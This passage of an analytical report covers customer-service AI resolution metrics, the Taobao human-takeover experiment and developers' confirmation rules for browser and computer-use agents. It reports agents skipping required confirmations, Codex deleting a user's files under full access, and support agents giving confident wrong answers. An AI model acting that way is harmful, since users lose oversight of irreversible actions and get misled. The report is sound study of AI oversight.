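The questions Fin receives also change. Curran writes that Fin is taking on more complex queries. If so, the average understates its progress. Companies have been connecting Fin to more of their systems, so it can now easily answer some questions that once went to staff. Intercom hasn't published the average by topic or difficulty, so outsiders can't correct for either effect.

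An agent can also raise its resolution rate by answering when it should have handed over. In *Meet Fin 2*, Intercom described more than 120 experiments on Fin and acknowledged that changes which raised the resolution rate often raised the hallucination rate, or the rate of made-up answers, too. The company says it kept the hallucination rate flat or lowered it, and it claimed 99.9% accuracy for Fin 2. Assumed resolutions can include convincing wrong answers as well as correct ones. For example, a customer whom Fin tells she has 60 days to return a coat may leave satisfied even if the limit is 30.

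Still, the increase from 51% to 67% is probably mostly a real improvement. It lasted well over a year and covered thousands of companies, and Intercom's account of the 2026 change describes a single earlier definition of involvement. A changing mix of customers could explain a few of the 16 points, but hardly all of them. Fin was very likely finishing a larger share of the conversations it took part in. The series doesn't show how many of the others reached an employee, or whether that share fell at the same rate.

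### Figures from individual companies

Companies that run their own support agents also publish rates, but each uses a different base:

| Company | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's help site | 70% | The 4.3 million inquiries its agent had handled there |
| Intercom's own support desk | Over 81% | All customer support volume |
| Lightspeed, using Fin | Up to 65% | Apparently conversations with AI involved, which were 99% of the total |
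| Fundrise, a property investment platform using Fin | Over 50% | Total support volume |

Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, resolved about 3 million inquiries by this count and left about 1.3 million unresolved. Salesforce doesn't disclose how many of the unresolved inquiries went to employees, and its announcement doesn't define "resolved". The 70% figure appears to be cumulative, so it can't show a trend. If the agent has improved, its current rate is above 70%. The figure also excludes customers who contacted Salesforce without using the agent, for example by phone.

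Intercom's own support desk is a better case study because *Transformation in action* also reports the growth in demand. Fin now resolves over 81% of the company's support volume, and demand has grown by more than 300% since 2022. The article also gives an initial resolution rate of over 25%, but that figure is not comparable with the 81% because it covered only the small group of customers who had Fin at the time, not all support volume.

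Taken literally, a 300% increase means that every 100 conversations in 2022 have become 400. If Fin resolves 81% of them, the remaining 19% is 76 conversations, only about a quarter fewer than in 2022. Customers will have abandoned some of the 76, so employees may see fewer. Intercom estimates that without Fin it would have needed at least 100 more support staff, which is consistent with the AI absorbing the growth while staff have about as much work as before.

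Part of that growth was also Intercom's choice, since one of its aims in 2022 was to offer support to website visitors and trial customers. If an AI agent makes support cheap enough to offer to more people, the automation rate can rise a lot without anyone losing access to an employee they would previously have reached. By contrast, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said his company had cut 4,000 customer-service jobs in favour of AI agents, according to ITPro.

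Figures for the most successful customers are even less representative. The ten best Fin customers in software and technology had an average automation rate of 98%, but Fin chose them for their high rates. Anthropic advertises in a case study that Fin resolves up to 86% of a customer's support volume, and Intercom presented the same figure in its launch talk as a peak resolution rate. Anthropic supplied the model for Fin 2 and uses Fin for its own support, so it has an interest in Fin as both a supplier and a customer.

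Fin's guide also reports that, in head-to-head tests run by customers, Fin resolved 73% of conversations, compared with 49% for Decagon and 50% for Forethought, two competing vendors. In principle, such tests are much better than comparing vendors' advertised averages, because if a company splits its customers randomly between two agents and applies the same definition of resolution to both, differences in customers and topics largely cancel out. But Fin doesn't say how many conversations the tests covered, how the companies split them or how they defined a resolution, and it would have had little reason to publish a test that it lost.

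### Who can check the figures

Intercom charges $0.99 per billable outcome and lets companies look up every conversation that produced one. Buyers can therefore check how those conversations were labeled, and they have a small financial reason to do so. They may not check strictly, however, because a support manager who recommended the agent also benefits from a high resolution rate.

Outsiders cannot reproduce Intercom's average or Salesforce's 70%, because each customer company can check only its own conversations. Neither vendor cites an outside audit alongside its figure. Intercom's reports already include most of the data needed to calculate a handoff rate, such as whether each conversation ended as confirmed, assumed, escalated or abandoned, and why Fin was constrained. If Intercom published monthly totals of these for a fixed group of companies, along with the number of Procedure handoffs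 and employee approvals, outsiders could calculate how often customers reached a person and whether that was becoming rarer.

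## A field experiment on human takeover at Alibaba

A resolution rate shows how often an AI agent finishes a conversation, but not what happens to customers who reach a person instead. The best evidence on those customers comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba gave some of Taobao's customer-service workers an AI agent to supervise and left others to work as before. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). One of the five authors works at Alibaba.

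### How the experiment worked

Taobao had about 38,000 service workers at the time. They worked remotely as independent contractors and answered customers by chat. Alibaba randomly selected 647 of them and randomly assigned 302 to a treatment group and 345 to a control group.

Alibaba's software sorted incoming chats into "AI-eligible" ones, which concerned standardised problems that the agent might solve alone, and "AI-ineligible" ones, which needed a person from the start. Treated workers supervised the agent on AI-eligible chats and handled the rest themselves, while control workers handled both kinds themselves. The software also labelled the control group's chats, so the researchers could compare the agent's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from start to finish.

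The agent ran on a large language model. It inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and then applied one of the standard Alibaba procedures that human workers also followed.

A chat could pass from the agent to the supervising worker in two ways. First, two algorithms monitored each conversation, one for frustration in the customer's language and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could handle. If either detected a high risk of failure, the system transferred the chat to the worker. Second, the worker could watch the chats on a separate screen and take one over without waiting for an alert. In both cases, the worker then finished the chat.

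Wang and colleagues have no separate category for customers who asked for a person, so those customers may be spread across several of the study's groups.

### What the random assignment shows

The researchers measured how each worker's results changed from 1–14 August, before the agent was introduced, to 15–31 August, when the treatment group had it. They then compared the treatment group's change with the control group's.

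| Chats | Duration | Customers who made contact again about the same issue within seven days | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 16.8% shorter | +2.3 percentage points, not significant | −0.412 |
| AI-ineligible | 1.8% shorter | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.091 |
| All | 3.2% shorter | +0.3 points, not significant | +0.055, not significant |

These results are the most reliable in the study because workers were randomly assigned to have the agent or not. AI-eligible chats became faster, but customers rated them much lower. Customers rated only 17% of chats, though the response rate was similar in both groups.

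Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on repeat contact, but that conclusion is fragile for AI-eligible chats. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase in repeat contact was almost the same, at 2.5 points, but became statistically significant, so more customers probably did have to come back. Repeat contact was also common with human workers, as 43% of all chats in the data led to another one.

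The improvement in AI-ineligible chats is more surprising, since the agent had no part in them. Treated workers switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. The authors infer that supervising the agent took less attention than answering the same customers directly, which left workers more attention for their other customers. The gain per chat was small, but AI-ineligible chats made up 94.2% of the total, so it offset the poor ratings of the agent's chats in the overall average.

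### What happened in the agent's chats

To find out how human takeover affected customers, Wang and colleagues divided the agent's chats by whether and how they had escalated. They then tried to match each one with a chat that a control worker had handled alone. The twelve matching variables included the topic, the customer's history with Taobao, the worker's earlier performance, and how negative and urgent a language model rated the customer's first message. They found a match for 11,069 of the agent's 11,507 chats.

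| What happened | Chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm escalated for a technical reason | 4,879 (44.1%) | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| The algorithm escalated because of the customer's emotion | 954 (8.6%) | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The supervisor took over | 1,362 (12.3%) | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 |
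| Nobody took over | 3,874 (35.0%) | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.858 |

The two duration columns differ because the researchers measured duration in logarithms and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. A coefficient of −0.646 means that a chat took e^−0.646, or 52%, of the time a human worker needed, so it was 48% shorter, not 64.6%. The same correction changes the 16.8% reduction for all AI-eligible chats to 15.5%.

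A person took over in 65% of the chats. When the agent had reached a technical limit, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the beginning, but customers gave it the same rating and came back no more often. After an emotional escalation, customers waited longest, came back more often and gave much lower ratings.

Chats that never reached a person were rated almost as badly. Weighting each group's change in rating by its share gives an average loss of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. Chats without any takeover account for about two thirds of the loss and emotional escalations for less than a fifth, so handling every angry customer perfectly would still have left most of it.

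Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in chats without a takeover to the agent's communication style, because repeat contact was no higher in those chats than in chats with human workers. That is plausible, and these were also probably the easiest chats, since neither the algorithms nor the supervisor prompted a takeover, so their ratings should have been good.

The matched comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised ones because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, but not which chats escalated. Adding up the matched estimates agrees with the randomised result for ratings, but not for repeat contact, where the sum shows almost no change and the randomised estimate was an increase of more than two points. Matching may therefore have missed some of the harm.

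### Why the emotional escalations went worst

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already quite negative. Technical escalations and supervisors' takeovers came much earlier. Customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional escalation, about three before a technical one, and between three and four before a supervisor stepped in. These rough estimates come from dividing the average number of exchanges after the takeover by the worker's average share of the chat.

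According to Wang and colleagues, workers who take over late, when the customer is already angry, see little hope of success and try less hard. The researchers connect this to learned helplessness, the psychological term for the passivity of people who have come to believe that their actions make no difference. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says that angry customers are hard to turn around and that workers know this.

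The evidence for reduced effort comes from what workers wrote after they took over. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 in technical ones. A language model judged 44% of workers in emotional escalations to be proactive, for example because they followed up without being asked, versus about 57% in the other two groups. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy.

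Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Workers answered less than a second more slowly after emotional escalations than after technical ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. The worker's share of the whole chat was also much lower, at 43% against 65%, but this follows almost automatically from a late takeover because the agent had already taken up more of the chat. The language model was also instructed to score conservatively when a chat contained little evidence, so shorter contributions would have received lower scores even from workers who were trying just as hard.

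A slower reply doesn't always make service worse. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in which AI suggested replies to 138 service employees across more than 250,000 conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, customers who reached an employee after a bot had failed suspected they were still talking to a bot if the employee answered very fast, and longer delays improved their mood.

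The alternative explanation is that the customers in emotional escalations were harder to satisfy from the start. Matching on the first message can't rule this out, because the first messages were nearly neutral, with negative sentiment averaging 1.73 out of 5 in the agent's chats and 1.67 in the matched human ones. A customer who politely asks about a refund may become furious with anybody when she learns that she won't get one. She would end up in the emotional group if she was talking to the agent, but with a control worker she would be one of many customers who had started with a similar question, most of whom never became angry. The comparison is therefore between customers who all became angry and a group who mostly didn't, which makes the agent and the human takeover look worse than they were.

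Zhang and Narayandas's results make this more plausible. Faster and more empathetic replies barely improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, because many of those complaints came from problems that no message could fix, such as recurring delivery failures.

Comparing the groups also suggests that reduced effort can't be the main explanation for the lower ratings. Workers made about as much effort after a supervisor's takeover as after a technical escalation, yet ratings fell by 0.524 after takeovers and hardly at all after technical escalations. Supervisors often stepped in because they saw early signs of frustration, so their customers were probably less happy to begin with. Workers may well make less effort after emotional escalations, but sending one message fewer is unlikely to lower a rating by almost a full point on a five-point scale.

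Time spent with the agent may itself have done some harm. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied phone calls to people who were late in repaying loans. When human callers replaced AI ones six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the repayment gap between AI and human callers. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the late amount than those whom humans had called throughout, and they were more likely to miss further payments. Because humans took over on a fixed day regardless of the borrower's mood, harder customers are a less likely explanation in that study, though debt collection differs from customer support.

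Pay may have mattered too. Alibaba paid workers by the chat and, on AI-ineligible chats, multiplied that pay by a quality bonus. For AI-eligible chats, Wang and colleagues describe only payment by volume. If the bonus didn't apply there, workers had little financial reason to spend time on chats they took over. The same terms applied to all takeovers, so pay can't explain why emotional ones went worse unless it led workers to neglect the most unpleasant chats.

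The advice to hand over early is therefore reasonable but unproven. Alibaba could test it by randomly varying the frustration alarm's sensitivity, so that similar customers reach a person at different points. An earlier alarm would also send workers some customers whom the agent would have satisfied, and the field experiment does not estimate that added workload.

### How much of Taobao's support the agent handled

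The 35% of chats without a takeover is easy to misread as the share of customer service that ran without people. Only 5.8% of the chats in the data were AI-eligible. That makes for a tiny automation rate:

5.8% × 35% ≈ 2%

If Alibaba had used the agent on every AI-eligible chat, people would still have handled about 98% of all chats, most of them from the first message. The other 2% may include some chats that customers gave up on. In the actual data, the agent completed fewer than 4,000 of 680,676 chats on its own, or about 0.6%. That total includes chats handled by control workers, who didn't have the agent, and probably chats from the two weeks before it was switched on.

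Supervising the agent was therefore a small part of each treated worker's day. If far more chats were eligible for AI, a worker might have to watch several at once and miss more early signs of frustration. Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise. These workers might step in sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and might gradually forget how to solve the problems themselves.

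The agent is also old by the standards of the field, since Alibaba developed it in May 2024. Alibaba extended it to all workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended. Fin's average resolution rate has risen considerably since then, so a current agent would probably finish more than 35% of Taobao's AI-eligible chats, and Alibaba could probably classify more chats as eligible. The results on angry customers may stay accurate for longer, since they depend partly on how people react. Lu believes the systems are improving but companies are still far from fully automating customer service.

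### Later field studies

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an earlier Taobao experiment in which AI drafted messages for workers instead of talking to customers, so it had no conversations to hand over. Two more recent studies, both by company employees, include handoffs in live customer service.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at T-Tech that works in the company's internal support software and writes to customers. The agent first learned from records of what human operators did, then suggested actions that operators could accept or correct. A second model, the critic, learned from those decisions to estimate whether an action was correct. The agent carries out an important action, such as sending a message, only if the critic's score for it is above a threshold.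 Otherwise it passes control to an operator and continues once the operator has dealt with the step.

T-Tech's agent thus hands over when it is unsure of its next step, possibly before the customer has noticed a problem, and the operator may need to do only that step. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, operators spent an average of 139 seconds per customer, 39% less than the 227 seconds they spent when working without the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which system had handled a case found no significant difference in correctness. The agent completed 45% of sessions without an operator, but this includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, which vendors count as assumed resolutions. The four main measures did not include customer ratings, on which the Taobao agent did worst.

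T-Tech also tested removing the requirement that operators confirm the end of each session. Operator time fell from 188 to 150 seconds per customer, again without a significant change in correctness. Borovkov and colleagues call this a 25% reduction, but the averages give 20%. Few companies publish direct measurements of the time a confirmation step takes. The critic's training data was flawed, however, because a rejection by an operator did not always mean the agent was wrong. The researchers examined 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37% of the rejections reflected the operator's preferences or optional steps.

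*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised test of two versions of a support assistant at Airbnb. In the old version, one model decided what to do and wrote the reply, so it could mention a transfer to staff without a separate decision to make one. In the new version, a large model decides whether to escalate by calling a dedicated tool, and a smaller model writes the reply and can't start an escalation itself.

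The share of replies that Airbnb classifies as hard escalations fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share of soft escalations from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the number of conversations that went to staff stayed roughly the same. Counting the assistant's escalation messages would therefore have wrongly suggested that human involvement had fallen by more than half. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by an estimated 5.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the test was too small to show whether the new version reduces the need for staff.

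### Deciding a handoff from the state of the conversation

Research on automatic handoffs predates today's language models. *Time to Transfer* (2020) described the task of monitoring a chat continuously to predict when the bot is about to fail, partly from the customer's negative emotions. Alibaba's two monitors follow the same idea. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, instead describe a customer-service agent for a financial platform in which the language model can propose a handoff but ordinary program code decides whether to make it.

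For each message, the system first loads the stored record of the conversation and shortens it to a fixed length. A language model then identifies the topic, rewrites the customer's question as a search query and may signal that a person seems necessary. The code checks this signal against the record. If the conditions for a handoff are met, the process ends there. Otherwise the system looks up help articles and applicable business rules, and the model chooses between an answer, a clarifying question and a handoff, within limits set by the code. The system then updates its record:

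new state = F(old state, the model's signal, the action taken, the current topic)

The state includes counts of how often the agent has asked for clarification and how often a handoff has come up. F is a fixed rule, so the same history always gives the same result. The counts reset to zero when the topic changes.

Suppose a customer asks why her withdrawal is frozen and then writes "agent". A simple keyword rule would transfer her immediately. Under Wu and colleagues' design, the code might require a second request, so the AI agent would try to answer first. They don't publish the thresholds, which each company could set for itself. Because the rule is in code, staff can trace exactly why a customer did or didn't reach them, which is valuable in a regulated business and impossible when the rule exists only in a model's judgment.

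The Taobao results make a weakness in this design more serious. Counts of failed attempts rise only after something has failed, so a high threshold guarantees a late handoff. Resetting the counts keeps an old problem from affecting a new one, but a customer who has sent five messages about one question and then raises another would start again from zero. Wu and colleagues also don't list the customer's mood among the things the state records. A company could reduce these problems by adding a frustration score to the state, or by letting a clear request for a person override the counts, as Fin does.

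After a handoff, the design also shows the employee the customer's question, the relevant part of the conversation, the agent's attempted answer and up to 50 help articles that the system found. The employee can mark the correct article, and developers use this to improve the search. With this information, the employee doesn't have to ask the customer to repeat everything, which could reduce the extra time that takeovers needed at Taobao.

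Wu and colleagues haven't shown that their rules choose the right moment to hand off to a human. They tested mainly whether the agent found and selected the right help article, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet comprehensively labelled its other actions. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new agent's sessions correct, compared with 79.0% of the old system's, in samples of 1,508 sessions each. But the two samples came from different entry points to customer service, and customers weren't randomly assigned to them. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports a direct test of handoff decisions by another developer's triage agent, which scored above 90% both on the share of its handoffs that were justified and on the share of necessary handoffs that it made, though only in its developers' own tests.

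## Published rules on when browser and computer-use agents must stop

A customer-service agent can pass a difficult case to an employee, but a browser agent can usually turn only to its user. The developer decides when the agent must turn to the user, and publishes many of these rules in launch posts, help pages and safety reports. These documents show what a company requires of its agent, which can differ from what the agent does. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Operator asked for about 92% of the confirmations its rules required.

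### Operator's rules in January 2025

OpenAI sorted the tasks and actions it expected of Operator by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It added safeguards for risky actions, such as completing a purchase, and ruled out a few tasks entirely, including buying and selling stocks.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts similar to those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email sent to the wrong person, an order for the wrong food, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and two bulk removals of email labels. Three of these five affected only the user's own records, so a rule limited to purchases and messages would have missed them. OpenAI's rule also covered changes such as deleting calendar events. OpenAI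 estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not show the calculation.

Operator was supposed to ask just before the final step. In one of OpenAI's examples, it wrote an email requesting a password reset and then asked whether to send it. In another, it selected all the emails under one label and asked before deleting them. By the same logic, Operator could add things to a shopping basket without asking, because a wrong item costs nothing until someone places the order. A late prompt gives users something definite to check, such as a finished email or a full basket, but they may have to check thirty groceries at once.

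Operator left logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors) to the user. According to OpenAI, watch mode applied to financial sites as well as email. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application. Under these rules, a user could log in to her bank and have Operator look for an old payment while she watched, but Operator would refuse to send money.

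OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation and to refuse certain tasks, so both safeguards depended on the model recognising the situation. Watch mode paused Operator regardless of the model's risk assessment. OpenAI also blocked some websites outright and ran a second model that could pause a task if something looked suspicious. Users could write instructions for particular sites, such as a preferred airline, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention a setting for turning confirmations off.

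### ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, it kept most of these rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the new agent asked the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and refused to make bank transfers. The user still had to actively supervise certain critical tasks, such as sending emails, and took over the browser to log in.

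The agent had changed more than its rules had. It could run commands in a terminal and read data from connected services such as Gmail, and far more people could use it. OpenAI acknowledged that these changes raised the overall risk despite stronger safeguards. The connections to other services were read-only, however. To act on those sites, the agent needed the user to log in through the browser, where she would normally see what it was about to do.

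Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. This is a problem for a rule that requires someone's approval, because a scheduled task may reach a purchase when nobody is there to approve it.

On OpenAI's Enterprise plan, ChatGPT agent was off until the owner of the company's workspace enabled it, and the owner could choose which employees had access. OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions, such as clicks. Employers therefore couldn't check from the logs whether the agent had done something without asking the employee.

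In the launch post, OpenAI said it expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful.

### GPT-5.4 and custom confirmation policies

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models, so developers who built on them got OpenAI's rules whether or not those rules suited their products. *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one result. The older model sometimes announced that it was confirming an action with the user, even for a screenshot, but sent nothing that the developer's software could acknowledge, so the process got stuck. The post is a single complaint and may describe a bug, but asking for confirmation before a screenshot does not protect anyone.

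With GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, OpenAI replaced the single policy with two. It trained the model to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a policy that each developer can write. The model receives both as text with the request. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them, so a developer's policy can add to the platform-wide one or fill in what it leaves open, but shouldn't override it.

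When OpenAI announced the model, it told developers they could use custom confirmation policies to suit different levels of risk tolerance. A company testing its own website with invented customers could therefore let the agent submit forms freely, while an accounting firm could require approval for every change to a record. OpenAI also said the new design made it possible for end users to set their own policies, such as stricter ones, but it did not offer them that option at launch.

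Because the policy is now text and not part of the model's training, OpenAI can change it quickly when it finds a problem. This is useful for safety but makes the rules harder for outsiders to track. The same model could stop for different things in April and in June, with no new model name or safety report to mark the change.

### What OpenAI advises developers to require

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends three levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, the user must take over for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection.

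At the middle level, the agent must ask immediately before it acts, even if the user has already requested the action. These actions include financial transactions, deleting data, sending or posting anything on the user's behalf, installing software, changing who has access to an account, medical-care actions and solving CAPTCHAs.

At the lowest level, permission in the user's original request is enough. An agent can then log in to a site that the user asked it to visit, upload files, pass an age check, or click through a website's "are you sure?" warning without asking again. Clicking through the warning weakens a safeguard that has nothing to do with AI. The warning is meant to make a person stop and think, but a user who gave permission in advance may never see it.

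The guide is looser than Operator's rules on CAPTCHAs and logins. Operator handed both to the user, whereas the guide requires only a confirmation for CAPTCHAs and accepts advance permission for logins.

The guide is stricter about personal data. The agent should confirm before it types sensitive information into a form, because OpenAI counts typing as sending. OpenAI defines sensitive information broadly, to include contact details, browsing history and precise location. An agent booking a dental appointment, for example, needs the user's approval to type her phone number, unless she has already approved that specific use, and needs approval again to submit the booking. OpenAI also advises developers to group risky actions into one confirmation when the actions are imminent and well defined, so the user may see a single prompt for both, and a log would then show only one confirmation.

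OpenAI recommends these levels but leaves much of the implementation to developers. It tells them to treat confirmation as part of their product design and offers sample instructions to adapt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* includes a sample that instructs the model to go ahead without asking if the user's intention is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk. The model should ask first when a step is irreversible, has effects outside the conversation, or depends on missing information that could change the result.

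A newer version of OpenAI's guide puts more weight on the developer's own software. It advises developers to apply controls in the application as well as in the model's instructions, and to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and the sending of data. This is sensible because a model can fail to follow a written rule, while a program that blocks every click on a "pay" button until a person approves it doesn't depend on the model following one.

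A confirmation step in software doesn't necessarily involve a person. In one of OpenAI's code samples, an agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The sample's "confirm" function checks whether the agent is typing "Mira" into the name field or clicking the button that creates the badge. If so, the program approves the action itself. This works well for a harmless exercise, but a developer who counted calls to "confirm" would record approvals that no human gave.

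OpenAI recommends that developers using GPT-6 Astra let the model write short scripts instead of sending single clicks. One script can contain several actions, so approving it may cover steps that an older agent would have proposed one at a time. To keep a prompt before a risky step, the developer's software has to stop the script before that step or keep the step out of the script.

### OpenAI's current browsers and desktop agent

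ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before it opens a new site, and MacStories saw this in its hands-on test. Users can instead choose "auto approve", in which ChatGPT checks the address and asks only if it seems unsafe, or "always allow", which OpenAI discourages. They can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting.

These settings don't affect confirmations for consequential actions, such as making a payment or confirming a booking, and OpenAI's help page describes no setting that removes these confirmations. An earlier version of the page advised users to check the recipient, item, price and proposed action before approving.

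Users now have to sign in less often because, after one login through the secure form, the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. A separate model checks for signs of phishing before the form appears.

Operator's watch mode paused the agent on financial sites if the user looked away. OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser don't mention watch mode, which would make little sense there because the browser can work while the user is away. OpenAI's examples include reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. The browser can work through a company's invoices overnight and stop only when it needs an answer.

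The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser that both the user and the agent can see. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has allowed the site or chosen a looser setting. Some web pages offer tools that ChatGPT can call directly. For these tools, OpenAI's rule on personal data is stricter than the one it recommends to developers. In *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation immediately before sharing sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the task.

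OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three permission levels for services that users connect to ChatGPT directly. ChatGPT can ask every time, read without asking but ask before making changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically.

#### Codex on the desktop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate ordinary Mac programs. It asks before using each new program, and the user can choose "Always allow" so that it doesn't ask about that program again. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. A person must always log in as the computer's administrator and approve the system's security and privacy prompts, because Codex can't. It also can't operate terminal programs or its own app, because that would let it get around its restrictions.

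Approving a whole program is much coarser than approving an action. If a user always allows her web browser, that one decision covers every site where she is signed in. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or account settings, whereas Operator's watch mode stopped the agent when the user left. In May 2026, OpenAI let Codex operate approved programs while the Mac's screen is off and locked, when nobody is watching on that computer, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported.

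Users can also let another AI model decide on requests that would otherwise wait for a person, including requests to visit a new website, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Requests to use a new desktop program still go to the user. The loosest mode, full access, lets the agent edit any file and run commands without approval. Neither mode is available until the user enables it in the settings, which only adds it to a menu, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*.

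TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that a bug led Codex to delete the folder that holds a Mac user's personal files, and that OpenAI said this happened only on computers where Codex had full access. The case doesn't show how common such accidents are, but a prompt before deletion would have given users a chance to prevent it.

Employers can limit these choices. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that administrators can block sites and programs, turn off automatic review of browser actions, and prevent employees from saving "Always allow" approvals. They can also set website approvals to last for one request or the whole conversation. An employee who sends ten requests involving the same site in one conversation could therefore see ten prompts at one company and one at another.

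### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome works inside the user's browser. In its older side panel, Claude could write a plan for the user to approve and then work independently within it. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, it still asked the user before downloading a file or entering sensitive information, and needed new permission to depart from the plan. Anthropic prohibited some actions even with the user's approval, including purchases, stock trades, creating accounts and permanently deleting files.

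The Cowork panel, which replaced the older one, has no plan to approve. In its most cautious setting, "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. For work involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic recommends watching closely or switching back from automatic to manual approval. With "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't ask and no automatic check reviews its actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. On some websites, Anthropic requires approval for every action.

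The clearest change is in the rules on purchases. Anthropic prohibited them in the older panel but allows them with confirmation in the Cowork panel, as OpenAI did from the start.

### Google and Perplexity

Google published its main rules for Gemini in Chrome, the agent in its browser, in a December 2025 post on Chrome's security. Gemini had to ask the user before making a purchase or payment, sending a message, or signing in with a password saved in Google's password manager. It also had to ask before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. Operator, by contrast, let the user supervise its visits to financial sites.

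Google also sells a computer-use model to developers. When Google released the first version in October 2025, a safety check assessed each action the model proposed and could label it as needing confirmation, in which case the developer's software had to ask the user. This resembles OpenAI's platform-wide policy, but the label came with the individual action, so it marked exactly when the developer's software had to stop. Google's *Computer Use* recommends close supervision for important tasks. It advises against using the model at all for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions whose errors can't be corrected, which is more cautious than OpenAI's current guide.

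Unlike developers that began with strict rules and then relaxed them, Perplexity began with a browser that worked autonomously once a user had started it. Its later agent, Computer, uses approval prompts. The two products do different work, so this is only weak evidence that Perplexity became stricter.

### Purchases authorised in advance

Nearly all of the rules above assume that the user approves each purchase just before the agent makes it. Payment companies and AI developers have also worked on ways for users to approve purchases in advance. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a shared technical standard for this. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

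If the user is present, she signs a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price, which works much like an ordinary confirmation. If she expects to be away, she signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy as soon as an offer meets them. For example, she might authorise up to $120 for a pair of running shoes in her size by Friday, and the agent could then buy a $110 pair on Wednesday without asking.

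A user who confirms each purchase only has to notice whether something is wrong with it, whereas a user who sets a spending limit in advance has to anticipate everything that could go wrong. When Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs, an $80 limit on the week's groceries would have allowed the purchase. A limit of $10 per item would have stopped it, but few people would think to set a price limit for eggs. Spending limits also don't prevent an agent from buying an unsuitable product at a reasonable price, such as the wrong brand of toothpaste.

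Limits do cap the damage. If a household lets its agent spend up to $80 a week on groceries for a year, the agent can spend at most 52 × $80 = $4,160 without asking again. The household gives one approval instead of 52, so its confirmation rate per order falls by 98%, even though it deliberately approved the whole amount. The signed record may also be better evidence in a dispute than a click on "approve", because it states exactly what the user agreed to.

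OpenAI's rules for browser agents don't allow standing approval for purchases. Its developer guide requires the agent to ask before every financial transaction, and the cloud browser is supposed to ask before each payment. But OpenAI does accept standing approval for other things, such as using a saved sign-in, running an always-allowed program or logging in, where the user decides once and the agent relies on that decision many times. If agents start to pay through a protocol like Google's instead of clicking through a shop's checkout page, the rule for purchases could change to allow standing approval too.

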